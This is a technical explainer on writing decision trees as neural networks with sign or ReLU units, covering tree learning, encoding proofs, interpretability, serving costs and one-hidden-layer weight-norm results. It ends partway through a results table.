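# Decision trees written as neural networks: encodings with sign and ReLU units, and what they make readable

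## Decision trees, network units and a small example

A decision tree is a predictive model that applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. A neural network is a predictive model that passes an input through layers of simple arithmetic units, with weights adjusted by training. The two have separate histories. *Automatic Construction of Decision Trees from Data* (Murthy, 1998) traces trees to statisticians exploring survey data, engineers interpreting satellite images in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers who wanted to obtain rules for expert systems with less effort. Even so, one can write a decision tree as a neural network that gives the same answers.

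People usually write trees as networks in order to train them. Trees do very well on tabular data, meaning records with named columns. But Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that many modern methods rely on gradient descent, which improves a model by small steps along a derivative. These include reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The standard way of growing a tree provides no derivative to follow. A tree in network form might provide one, and one could then read the trained network back as a tree.

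### Tests, paths and leaves

A tree begins at its root. Each internal node, including the root, holds a test, and each outcome of the test leads to a child node. A node without children is a leaf, and it holds an answer, which can be a class, a number or a small linear model. To classify an input, one applies the root's test, moves to the matching child, and repeats until reaching a leaf. The tests and outcomes along the way form the path to that leaf. The depth of the tree is the length of its longest path.

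A tree's size can be much larger than its depth. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, but each input goes through only 10 of them. An unbalanced tree, however, can be a long chain with nearly as many tests on its longest path as it has leaves.

Each leaf owns a region of the input space, namely all the inputs that end up there. The regions do not overlap and together they cover everything, so Marton writes the whole tree as a sum over leaves:

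t(x) = Σ λₗ · 1[x ∈ Rₗ]

Here Rₗ is the region of leaf l, λₗ is that leaf's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if x lies in Rₗ and 0 otherwise. For each x, exactly one bracket equals 1.

The shape of the regions depends on the tests. An axis-aligned tree compares one feature with one threshold at each node, so its regions are boxes, some of them open-ended. An oblique tree can combine several features in one test. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines an oblique tree's tests as ⟨w, x⟩ + b > 0, where w is a list of weights, ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, and b is a constant. Each test cuts the space along a flat surface, so the regions are polyhedra, shapes with flat sides at any angle.

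All of this describes a hard tree, which sends each input down one path. A soft tree sends each input down every path, gives each path a weight, and takes the weighted average of the leaves, so it runs all 1,023 tests instead of 10.

### The running example

The example used throughout is a tree with two features, x1 and x2. A positive test value sends the input to the right child, and a negative value sends it to the left. The root test T0 is x1 − 3. The root's left child holds T1, which is x2 − 2, and its right child holds T2, which is x1 − x2 − 1. T0 and T1 are axis-aligned, while T2 is oblique.

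| Leaf | Tests on its path | Region | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T0 negative, T1 negative | x1 < 3 and x2 < 2 | 0 |
| B | T0 negative, T1 positive | x1 < 3 and x2 > 2 | 1 |
| C | T0 positive, T2 negative | x1 > 3 and x2 > x1 − 1 | 0 |
| D | T0 positive, T2 positive | x1 > 3 and x2 < x1 − 1 | 1 |

For the input (5, 1), T0 gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is positive, so the input goes right. T2 gives 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is also positive, so the input reaches leaf D and is assigned class 1. T1 would give −1, but the tree never computes it because T1 is not on the path.

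A and B are quarter-planes to the left of the line x1 = 3. C and D are wedges to its right, separated by a slanted line. An axis-aligned tree of finite size can only approximate the slanted line with a staircase of boxes, and a finer staircase takes more tests. An input exactly on a boundary gives a test value of zero. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) assumes that such ties almost surely do not happen, and this example does the same.

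### How a tree grows from data, and why the best one is hard to find

Most methods build trees greedily from the top. The best-known is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984. CART starts with all the training examples at the root and scores every test of one feature against one threshold. It keeps the test that leaves the two groups most uniform in class, then repeats the search inside each group until the group contains a single class or a stopping rule applies. The usual measure for classification is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes.

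Marton illustrates this with an invented set of 20 Titanic passengers, 7 of whom survive. The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.35² − 0.65² = 0.455. A cut at age 18.5 separates 4 younger passengers, 3 of them survivors, from 16 older ones, 4 of them survivors. Both groups have an impurity of 0.375, so the cut reduces impurity by 0.080, whereas a cut between low and high fares barely reduces it. CART puts age at the root because the cut at 18.5 reduces impurity the most.

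CART never revisits a choice. Its tree for the passengers has four tests and classifies 85% of the training examples correctly, while a variant that looks one test further ahead finds a tree with five tests that classifies 90% correctly. Marton designed the data to bring out such differences, so the gap is an illustration, not an estimate. Murthy cites a proof that greedy splitting can do arbitrarily worse than the best tree, but also experiments in which the expected depth of greedy trees was very close to the optimum. More recently, *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that greedy trees are larger than optimal ones on average, and less accurate on new data when both are limited to the same depth. These findings are compatible because a tree can have short paths and still contain unnecessary nodes.

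Finding the best tree directly is NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the data could also be used to solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems in polynomial time. *Machine Learning I*, lecture notes by Irmai, Stein and Andres (2024), gives a short proof that starts from one of those problems, exact cover by 3-sets. This is the problem of deciding, given 3n elements and a list of triples, whether there are n triples that together contain each element exactly once.

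To turn this into a question about trees, we make each triple a yes-or-no feature. Each element becomes a training example of class 1, with a "yes" for each triple that contains it. One more example, of class 0, has "no" everywhere. The question is then whether a tree of depth at most n can classify all the examples correctly.

If an exact cover exists, such a tree can be built by testing the cover's n triples one after another and answering 1 at the first "yes". Conversely, if such a tree exists, the extra example takes the "no" branch at every test and must end at a leaf of class 0. An element that belonged to none of the triples on this path would reach the same leaf and get the wrong class. The triples on the path therefore contain all 3n elements, and since there are at most n triples with three elements each, no element can appear twice. Finding the shallowest tree is thus at least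 as hard as finding an exact cover.

Optimising trees for other goals is also hard. Murthy lists Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 proof for trees that minimise the expected number of tests. For oblique trees, even finding the single linear cut that misclassifies the fewest points is NP-hard. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) cites a proof by Koch, Strassle and Tan that the hardness remains when an error of 1% is allowed. Exact solvers exist, but Marton considers them impractical beyond shallow trees.

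### The units of a network

The basic part of a neural network is the linear layer. It takes an input vector x and returns Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants called biases. Each row of W, together with its bias, produces one weighted sum of the features, and that is precisely the quantity that an oblique test compares with zero. One linear layer with three rows computes all the tests of the example:

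- T0 has weights (1, 0) and bias −3.
- T1 has weights (0, 1) and bias −2.
- T2 has weights (1, −1) and bias −1.

For the input (5, 1), the layer returns (2, −1, 3). It computes T1 along with the others, although the tree would skip it.

Stacked linear layers only make another linear layer, so networks place nonlinear units between them. A sign unit outputs +1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one, so it turns (2, −1, 3) into (+1, −1, +1). A step unit does the same with 1 and 0. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns all others into zero, so the same vector becomes (2, 0, 3). If the unit is used to test whether its input is positive, a sign unit preserves only the result, while a ReLU unit also preserves the margin by which the input passed, but not the margin by which it failed.

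A classifier usually ends with argmax, the operation that picks the output with the highest score. From the scores (0.2, 1.5, 0.7), argmax picks the second.

### Why a hard test gives gradient descent nothing to follow

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. It then moves each parameter θ a little way against the derivative of the loss J:

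θ ← θ − η · ∂J/∂θ

The step size η is a small positive number. If the derivative is zero, the parameter stays where it is.

Gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold of a hard test. The root test of the example can be written as x1 − c, with c = 3. For the input (5, 1), raising c to 3.1 lowers the test value from 2 to 1.9, which is still positive, so the path, leaf, class and loss stay the same. Nothing changes until c reaches 5, where the input switches to the left branch, T1 sends it to leaf A, and its class jumps from 1 to 0. The class has no derivative with respect to c at that jump. Over a whole training set, the loss as a function of c is flat between neighbouring data values and can jump at the values themselves. Its derivative is therefore zero at all but isolated points, and gradient descent leaves c unchanged however bad the tree is.

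This problem affects only the routing, not the answers in the leaves. If leaf D held a number, the output for (5, 1) would rise and fall with that number, so gradient descent could tune it. As Panda and colleagues note, argmax causes the same problem when a model uses it to select one leaf, because a small change in the scores normally leaves the same leaf selected.

Early neural networks also used flat threshold units. According to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, this flatness drove the field to smooth, S-shaped units that gradients could train. The later success of ReLU networks showed that units need not be smooth everywhere. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, but its slope is 1 on the positive side, so a gradient gets through whenever the unit is on. Karthikeyan and colleagues name the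 hard threshold as a key challenge in learning trees, and the training methods for encoded trees differ mainly in how they handle it.

### What "interpretable by design" means

People often call decision trees interpretable by design, meaning that the model is its own explanation and needs no second method to explain it afterwards. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such claims mix up several properties, and separated three of them.

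A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The example tree easily meets this standard because any input needs only two tests and a little subtraction. Lipton adds that simulatability may need to be judged separately for a single prediction and for the whole tree, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. In the full tree of depth 10, following one decision takes 10 tests, while understanding the whole model means taking in all 1,023. Lipton therefore denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable and holds that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of the standard decision trees in its comparison to keep them simulatable.

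Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the example, T0 means "x1 is above 3" and T2 means "x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1". The second explanation is still plain if the two features are in comparable units, but no plain sentence describes an oblique test with forty weights. The features must also mean something by themselves, so trees over anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable.

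Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, whereas deep learning comes with no advance guarantee that it will work on a new problem. CART falls between the two, since its steps are easy to follow but may not lead to the best tree. A tree trained by gradient descent is as readable as any other tree of its size, but guarantees about its training are as hard to give as they are for a network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* later uses the term more broadly, requiring the process from input to output to be open to scrutiny. A network with published weights would arguably meet that standard. Lipton's narrower sense is more useful here because it separates the finished tree from the method used to find it.

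If a tree and a network compute the same function, they give the same answer to every input, so they are equally accurate and no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. A network for the example tree has only a few dozen weights, so a patient person could work through it by hand. Any benefit of the tree form must therefore come from how it lays out the function. It may reduce how much a person must read to follow one decision, or let a computer answer certain questions about the function quickly.

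## Encoding a tree with sign units

One can write a tree's answer as a logical formula. Each leaf is an AND of the test outcomes on its path, and each class is an OR of its leaves. The running example gives class 1 if T0 is negative and T1 is positive, or if T0 and T2 are both positive. Sign units can compute both AND and OR, so the tree becomes a network with one layer for the tests, one for the ANDs and one for the ORs. Sethi published this mapping in 1990 as "entropy nets". In 1991, Brent's *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets* used it for trees with oblique tests.

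### The three layers

The first layer has one sign unit per test, and each unit uses the weights and bias of its test. As computed earlier, the layer turns the input (5, 1) into (+1, −1, +1).

The second layer has one unit per leaf. In the version of Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, a leaf unit takes input only from the tests on its path. The connection has weight +1 where the path goes right and −1 where it goes left. The bias is minus the path length, plus one half:

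vₗ = sign( Σ bₖₗ uₖ − ℓₗ + ½ )

Here uₖ is the output of test k, bₖₗ is its weight (+1 or −1) for leaf l, ℓₗ is the length of the path to leaf l, and the sum is over the tests on that path. A leaf unit "fires" when it outputs +1. Every path in the example has length 2, so every bias is −1.5.

| Leaf | Signed sum | Value at (5, 1) | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −u0 − u1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
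| B | −u0 + u1 | −2 | −3.5 | −1 |
| C | u0 − u2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| D | u0 + u2 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 |

Only D reaches its path length of 2, and D is the leaf that the tree selects.

For classification, the output layer has one OR unit per class. If a class has q leaves, its unit adds their outputs and a bias of q − 1. The total is −1 when no leaf in the class fires and +1 when one does. For class 1, with leaves B and D, this gives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the unit fires. For class 0, it gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

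If the leaves hold numbers, the output layer computes the sum over leaves given earlier instead. The quantity (vₗ + 1)/2 is 1 for the leaf that fires and 0 for all others, so it can replace the bracket in that sum. Biau and colleagues therefore give each leaf unit an output weight of half its leaf's value and set the output bias to half the sum of all the values. For leaves that hold small linear models, Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, add a shortcut from the input to the output. There the network multiplies each last-layer output by a linear function of the input, so only the selected leaf's function contributes to the result.

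### Why exactly one leaf fires

If j of the ℓ tests on a leaf's path come out differently from what the path requires, the signed sum is (ℓ − j) − j = ℓ − 2j, because each correct outcome adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts 1. Adding the bias, ½ − ℓ, makes the leaf unit's input ½ − 2j. This is ½ if j = 0 and at most −3/2 otherwise, so the unit fires if and only if every test on its path comes out as required.

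At least one leaf meets this condition, because following the outcomes down from the root always ends at a leaf. Two leaves cannot both meet it, because their paths separate at some node where one path requires +1 and the other −1, and the unit for that test has only one output.

The proof requires only that each first-layer unit outputs +1 or −1, so it also covers output patterns that no input can produce. In the example, the three boundary lines all pass through the point (3, 2), so only six of the eight possible patterns occur. T0 cannot be positive while T1 and T2 are both negative, for instance, because that would require x1 > 3, x2 < 2 and x1 − x2 < 1. Given that pattern, the network would still select leaf C.

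The one half in the bias is a convenient choice, since with sign units any bias strictly between −ℓ and −ℓ + 2 works. With step units, which output 1 when a condition on the path holds and 0 when it fails, the bias must lie between −ℓ and −ℓ + 1, and one half gives the midpoint. Kumano and Akutsu (2022) use step units in the first layer in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*. When j conditions fail, the sum is ℓ − j and the leaf unit receives ½ − j. Banerjee, in *Initializing Neural Networks using Decision Trees*, multiplies the weights and biases by 5. A leaf with two conditions then has a bias of −7.5, so its unit receives 2.5 if both hold and −2.5 if one fails. The scaling makes no difference to a hard step, but Banerjee replaces the steps with smooth curves for training, and larger weights bring these curves closer to a step.

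A single hidden layer would not be enough for this tree. The output would then be a weighted sum of step units applied to linear functions of the input. Crossing the line x1 = 3 from left to right would change the output by the same amount everywhere along the line, apart from isolated points, because only the units with that line as their boundary switch. In the example, however, the class rises from 0 to 1 below the point (3, 2), where A borders D, and falls from 1 to 0 above it, where B borders C. Khalife and colleagues prove more generally that, with two or more features, two hidden layers of step units are enough to represent every function that is constant on finitely many polyhedral pieces, but one is not.

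### Inputs exactly on a boundary

The encoding matches the tree on every input, including those on a boundary, if the sign units treat zero as the tree does. In the trees of Biau and colleagues, an input whose feature equals the threshold goes right, so their sign unit outputs +1 at zero. Brent's tests require a value strictly above zero, so zero must count as negative. If the conventions differ, the network still selects exactly one leaf, but for an input on a boundary it may be the leaf on the other side. The input to a leaf unit is never zero, because it is always a whole number plus one half.

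Many numerical libraries define the sign of zero as zero, which breaks the construction. If there is a tie at a split on the path, the correct leaf's sum is one less than its path length, so its unit receives −½ and no leaf fires.

Some trees mix "at least" and "more than" tests. Kumano and Akutsu handle this by giving each branch its own first-layer unit, which doubles the size of that layer, but one unit per test is enough. A test value t is above zero exactly when −t is not at least zero, so one can encode a "more than" test by reversing the signs of its weights and bias and of its connections to the leaves.

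### The network as matrix products

If we stack the weights of each layer into a matrix, the whole tree becomes three products:

u = sign(Wx + b)
v = sign(Su − ℓ + ½)
y = Vv + c

Each row of W is a test and each row of S is a path. V and c hold the output weights and biases, and ℓ is the list of path lengths. In the example, the rows of W are the test weights listed earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of S are:

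| Row of S | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | +1 | 0 | +1 |

An axis-aligned test is a row of W with one nonzero entry, while an oblique test is a row with several. The other two layers are the same for both kinds of test.

Oblique rows can nevertheless make the tree much smaller. One example is the parity of d binary features, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. An axis-aligned tree must test every feature on every path, because changing an untested feature would change the parity but not the leaf. It therefore needs 2ᵈ leaves, over a million for 20 features. Brent points out that a tree that cuts on the sum of the features, at ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, needs only d tests and d + 1 leaves. Finding such a tree from data is harder. Brent's program succeeded with up to 6 features, but with 10 features and about half of the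 1,024 possible inputs as training data, its best tree had 19 tests and an error rate of 3.2%.

*A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (Nakandala, Saur and colleagues, 2020) uses the matrix form in Hummingbird, a compiler that turns trained models into operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers used by neural network software. Tree libraries mostly ran on ordinary processors, but a tree written as matrix products can run wherever neural network software runs, including on graphics processors (GPUs) and many other devices.

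Hummingbird uses ones and zeros and processes a whole batch of inputs together. A first matrix product picks out the feature that each test needs, and a comparison with the thresholds gives 1 where the input should go left and 0 where it should go right. For (5, 1), the comparisons x1 < 3, x2 < 2 and x1 − x2 < 1 give (0, 1, 0). A second product computes a total for each leaf, adding 1 for each true comparison where the leaf's path goes left and subtracting 1 for each true comparison where it goes right. Hummingbird selects the leaf whose total equals the number of left turns on its path. The totals for A to D are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the numbers of left turns are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so only D matches. A third product looks up its class. The totals fall short of the numbers of left turns by 1, 2, 1 and 0, which are the numbers of wrong outcomes j in the proof, so the equality check identifies the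 same leaf as the bias and the sign.

### How many units and weights

A tree with m tests has m + 1 leaves, because each new test replaces one leaf with two. The encoding therefore has 2m + 1 hidden units, plus the outputs, so the example needs seven hidden units. With only two classes, one can leave out the units for one class's leaves and predict that class when none of the remaining leaf units fires. This reduces the example to five.

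Brent's tree for diagnosing soybean diseases had 20 tests, 21 leaves and 17 classes. Thirteen of the classes had a single leaf each, so their OR units only passed on that leaf's value. Using those 13 leaf units as outputs reduces the number of hidden units from 41 to 28.

This encoding is small for a step network. Khalife and colleagues prove that p(p + 1)/2 + 1 hidden units always suffice for a function with p constant pieces, if errors on the boundaries do not matter. For 1,024 pieces that is 524,801 units, whereas a tree with 1,024 leaves needs 2,047. Their bound is larger because it also covers arrangements of pieces that no small set of nested cuts produces.

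Each leaf unit has one connection for each test on its path, so the number of connections in the second layer is the sum of all path lengths. The following table gives the count for a full tree of depth 10 with axis-aligned tests on 50 features and a number in each leaf. The last column uses the formula of Biau and colleagues for a network with the same units but every possible connection.

| Weights and biases | Tree-shaped network | Fully connected network |
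|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2,046 | 52,173 |
| Leaves | 11,264 | 1,048,576 |
| Output | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| Total | 14,335 | 1,101,774 |

The tree-shaped network's parameter count does not depend on the number of features, because each test uses only one. If every test were oblique and used all 50 features, the first layer would need as many parameters as in the fully connected network, but the second layer would stay sparse. An unbalanced tree loses much of this sparsity. If the 1,023 tests form a single chain, the path lengths add up to 524,799. Banerjee shortens some paths by dropping redundant conditions. For example, a path that requires both x1 > 2 and x1 > 5 needs only the second condition.

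### The cost of evaluating every test

Like a soft tree, the network evaluates every test for every input, and it also computes all m + 1 leaf sums. According to Brent, the network takes on the order of n·m operations for n features, while a balanced tree takes on the order of n·log m. Brent recommends the tree on any computer that does one operation at a time.

On parallel hardware, a large matrix product can take less time than a short series of dependent steps. Nakandala and colleagues found the matrix form fastest for trees of depth up to 3 on a CPU and up to 10 on a GPU, and also for small batches of inputs. These limits come from one machine with late-2010s hardware and will differ on other machines. Because the wasted work doubles with each level of a full tree, a faster chip extends the useful depth by only a few levels.

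For deeper trees, Hummingbird does not use the AND and OR layers. It stores each input's current node, looks up that node's feature, threshold and children for the whole batch, and moves every input down one level at a time. In the main CPU benchmark, with 500 trees of depth up to 8 and batches of 10,000 inputs, Hummingbird's fastest version ranged from 20% slower than existing software to twice as fast. The compiler's rules select traversal for trees of that depth on a CPU, so the result is evidence for the speed of tensor software more than for that of the sign-unit encoding.

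### Forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees or takes their majority vote. Each tree is grown with some randomness in its data and choice of features. Biau and colleagues encode a forest by placing the trees' networks side by side. The first-layer matrices join into one wide layer. The second-layer matrix is block-diagonal, with one block of path weights per tree and zeros outside the blocks. For M trees with K leaves each, the combined network has M(K − 1) test units and MK leaf units, and its output layer averages the selected leaf values.

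To take a majority vote over a forest of M trees, Kumano and Akutsu have each class output sum the leaf units of that class across all the trees. With step units, each sum is the number of trees voting for the class, and argmax picks the class with the most votes. The forest thus needs no more layers than a single tree. But one leaf per tree fires for each input, so a person has to read M paths to follow the decision.

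### What the early encodings were for

Brent wanted a faster way to train networks. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, was slow, and the user had to guess the number of hidden units beforehand. Growing a tree determines this number automatically. It also splits the training into small problems, since each cut has only as many parameters as there are features, and cuts lower in the tree involve fewer examples. Brent estimated that for a balanced tree with m cuts, this should be faster than back-propagation by a factor on the order of m²/log m.

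The experiments supported the claim about speed. On recordings of ten vowel sounds by Australian speakers, the tree took 364 seconds to train and misclassified 16% of the test examples, while back-propagation took several hours and misclassified 23% to 30%. The accuracy figures are weak evidence, because the test set had only about 30 recordings and the tree did well only after Brent had compressed the 84 features to 15. The network built from the tree gives the same answers, so the conversion does not affect accuracy. Brent thought the network could be run on parallel hardware or used as a starting point for further training by back-propagation.

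Banerjee took up the second use, as did Biau and colleagues. They replaced the hard units with smooth ones and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. For them, a tree supplies a sensible architecture and good initial weights. Biau and colleagues aimed to improve on the predictions of forests, though they mention that a network with sparse, tree-shaped connections keeps some interpretability. None of this early work used the encoding mainly to explain a network's decisions.

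Work from 2026 continues in both directions. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) builds networks that make no errors on their training data, and choosing the first layer produces an oblique tree as a by-product. The second layer has one unit per leaf, and exactly one of these units is active for each example. *Editable XAI* (2026) is mainly concerned with explanation. Its software converts a user-written tree into an equivalent network with two first-layer units for each test, one per outcome. Gradient descent can then adjust the user's rules once smooth units replace the hard ones.

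## Approximating a tree's output with ReLU units

Most current networks use ReLU units, whose output, unlike that of sign units, changes continuously with their input. Any finite ReLU network is also continuous, because sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous. A hard tree's output jumps, as it does in the running example from 0 to 1 where leaf A borders leaf D. A continuous function that is 0 everywhere on one side of that border cannot be 1 everywhere on the other, so no finite ReLU network outputs the tree's value on every input, even if errors exactly on the boundary are ignored.

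A ReLU network can still match the tree's output everywhere except close to a boundary. It can also score the leaves, with argmax applied afterwards to produce the jump, but then the network outputs scores instead of the tree's value. This section covers only networks that output the value itself.

### Ramps in place of steps

The usual approximation replaces each hard test with a steep ramp made of two ReLU units. For a test value z and a steepness k, the ramp is

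r(z) = ReLU(kz + ½) − ReLU(kz − ½)

Below z = −1/(2k), both units are off and the ramp is 0. Above z = 1/(2k), both are on and their difference is 1. In between, the ramp rises linearly from 0 to 1. Inputs in this range form a slab around the test's boundary, with width 1/k in units of the test value.

A leaf unit then combines the D tests on its path. Let q be r(z) where the path goes right and 1 − r(z) where it goes left. The leaf's activity is

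h = ReLU(q₁ + … + q_D − (D − 1))

Like the leaf units described earlier, this unit acts as an AND, with activity 1 if every condition is 1 and 0 if any condition is 0. The output layer sums the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf's activity. The example needs ten hidden units (six ramp units and four leaf units), compared with seven in the sign-unit version.

*TreePIN²*, by Wang, Sun and Chen (2026), builds the same AND one condition at a time, with ReLU(h + q − 1) at each step. Each step only subtracts, so setting negative values to zero along the way gives the same result as doing so once at the end. *Editable XAI* also uses this step, under its name in many-valued logic, the Łukasiewicz conjunction.

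The network can be wrong only where an input lies in the slab of a test on its own path through the tree. Outside those slabs, every condition on the correct path is exactly 1, so the correct leaf has activity 1. As in the sign-unit encoding, every other leaf shares a test with the correct path but requires the opposite outcome, so its activity is 0. The output is therefore correct even if the input lies in the slabs of tests elsewhere in the tree.

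With k = 10, each slab extends 0.05 to either side. For the input (3.02, 1), T0 is 0.02, T1 is −1 and T2 is 1.02, which give ramp values of 0.7, 0 and 1. Leaf A has activity 0.3 + 1 − 1 = 0.3, leaf D has 0.7 + 1 − 1 = 0.7, and leaves B and C have 0. The network outputs 0.7, whereas the tree outputs 1.

Here the activities still add up to 1, but near a corner they don't. At (3.02, 2.01), the three ramps give 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Leaf C has activity 0.1, leaf D has 0.3, and the other two have 0, so the total is only 0.4.

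Within a slab, the network can even predict the wrong class. Suppose T2 tested a third feature. An input could then pass T0 with a ramp value of 0.55 and T2 with 0.6. Its correct leaf, D, would have an activity of only 0.15. If the input also clearly fails T1, leaf A has an activity of 0.45, and the network predicts class 0. A larger k makes such inputs rarer but cannot eliminate them.

Smooth S-shaped curves spread the error further because they never quite reach 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues, who use such curves to initialize networks for training, note that three conditions of 0.9 give a leaf an activity of 0.7. By the same formula, ten such conditions give 0, so the correct leaf is not activated. Before training, their networks did worse than the source tree on 11 of 12 tasks.

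### What the equivalence theorem covers

Kumano and Akutsu prove that any decision tree or random forest with n nodes has an equivalent ReLU network with O(n) nodes (at most a fixed multiple of n). The network has depth 3, counting the output layer. The result was already known for step units and S-shaped units. Their proof starts from the step-unit network described earlier and replaces each step unit with the difference of two ReLU units, ReLU(z/ε + 1) − ReLU(z/ε), for a small ε. This difference is again a ramp, shifted so that it ends at z = 0. The proof also works for leaky ReLU and for any other piecewise linear unit whose slopes at the far left and far right differ.

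The theorem is consistent with the continuity argument because it covers only a finite set of inputs, fixed in advance. Kumano and Akutsu justify this restriction by noting that computers store numbers with finite precision. With finitely many inputs, one can shift each threshold slightly so that no input lies on a boundary, then choose ε small enough that no input lies in a slab. The theorem also uses "equivalent" to mean only that the highest output belongs to the right class.

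The required steepness depends on the set. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 3 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a ramp that fits between two of them needs a k of about 4 million. If the set is only the training data, a much smaller k may be enough, but the theorem then does not apply to new inputs, some of which may fall into a slab. The result is best read as a bound on size, since replacing steps with ReLU units at most doubles the number of hidden units.

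### The cost of doing it with one hidden layer

The construction above uses two hidden layers. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) asks what happens with only one hidden layer of unlimited width but limited weights. The measure used is Radon total variation, which can be understood as half the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding biases, that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks computing a given function can reach or approach. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) introduced this measure. It matters in practice because weight decay, a common training penalty, pushes the same sum down.

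With one input feature, the cost is essentially the total change in the function's slope. The ramp has slope 0, then k, then 0 again, so it costs 2k. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula to d features. It uses the Radon transform Rf(β, t), which integrates f over the flat slice at offset t perpendicular to the direction β. For odd d, and up to a constant, the cost is

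∫∫ | ∂ᵈ⁺¹ Rf(β, t) / ∂tᵈ⁺¹ | dt dβ

The formula adds up how abruptly the function's integral over a slice changes as the slice moves in every direction. For even d, it needs an additional filter.

Kumar proves that a hard tree whose class-1 region is bounded has infinite cost, for any number of features. As a slice perpendicular to an axis enters a box, the integral of the tree's output over the slice jumps from zero to the box's full cross-section. For slightly tilted slices, the jump becomes a very steep climb, and the derivatives of these climbs add up to infinity.

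A shorter argument uses the network's slope. A unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a has a slope of at most |a|·‖w‖, which is at most ½(a² + ‖w‖²). Adding these bounds over all units shows that the network's slope is at most half the sum of its squared weights. For a score to rise from 0 to 1 within a distance s, this quantity must be at least 1/s, and for a jump it would have to be infinite.

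Smoothing removes the jump, so one might expect it to make the cost finite. Kumar examines three kinds of smoothing.

With one feature and ramps that do not overlap, the cost is finite. Kumar concludes that it is generally infinite with two or more features, citing a proposition of Ongie and colleagues about continuous piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded region and have kinks in different directions. As with a single layer of step units, the difficulty is that a unit's kink runs along an entire line or plane, while the edge of a box stops at a corner. The proposition does not quite fit Kumar's definition, which multiplies the ramps together, because the product of ramps in two features is curved at the corners. The ReLU-AND above fits better because it is piecewise linear.

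**Sigmoids.** Smoothing with these S-shaped curves also gives an infinite cost once there are two tests, but the theorem assumes that all the test directions are at right angles to each other. If the tests are axis-aligned, each feature then appears in at most one test, so the region extends to infinity, like leaf A in the example. A closed box needs two tests per feature, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A lemma in Kumar's appendix gives a finite cost to any function whose derivatives of order d + 1 exist, are continuous and have finite integrals, and a sigmoid-smoothed closed box satisfies this. The infinite cost therefore comes from the open-ended region, and Kumar's summary that sigmoid smoothing has infinite cost is too broad.

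**Gaussian blur** replaces the tree's value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it, using a bell curve of width σ as the weights. The cost is then finite and at most C·√d·(√2·e/σ)ᵈ times the volume of the region. For σ = 0.1, each additional feature multiplies this bound by about 38. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not prove that the true cost grows exponentially. The derivation in the appendix has one more factor of 1/σ than the final formula.

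Ramps require infinite total weight only in networks with one hidden layer. The ten-unit network for the example computes the ramp version of its tree with finite weights. A second hidden layer makes the corners possible but not the jump, because a ReLU network of any depth is continuous.

### Recovering the box with a threshold

If the score only has to be on the right side of a threshold, a single box can be represented at finite cost. Kumar constructs a smooth score that is exactly 1 inside the box and falls off outside at a rate λ, so the inputs with a score of at least 1 are exactly those in the box. The cost is finite for every λ.

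A gentle fall-off needs a smaller network, but it leaves the score well above 0 for many inputs outside the box. If the inputs are spread evenly near the boundary, doubling λ halves the bound on the average error, but it multiplies the largest term in the bound on network size by 2ᵈ, which is 32 for five features. The score also barely drops just outside the box, so a tiny error would move the boundary set by the exact threshold, and a finite ReLU network can only approximate this curved score. To draw the boundary in a figure, Kumar uses the level 1 − 10⁻¹².

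For classification alone, a simpler score works. It is the negative of the total amount by which an input exceeds the box's upper limits or falls below its lower ones, so it is 0 inside the box and negative outside. Computing it takes at most 2d ReLU units in one hidden layer, one for each limit.

Kumar's main experiment uses a box in five dimensions that contains about 60% of the inputs, which are spread evenly over the unit cube. Networks with one hidden layer trained on 80,000 examples, with another 20,000 for choosing the threshold and 20,000 for testing. The cost of the trained weights rose with width:

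| Hidden units | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
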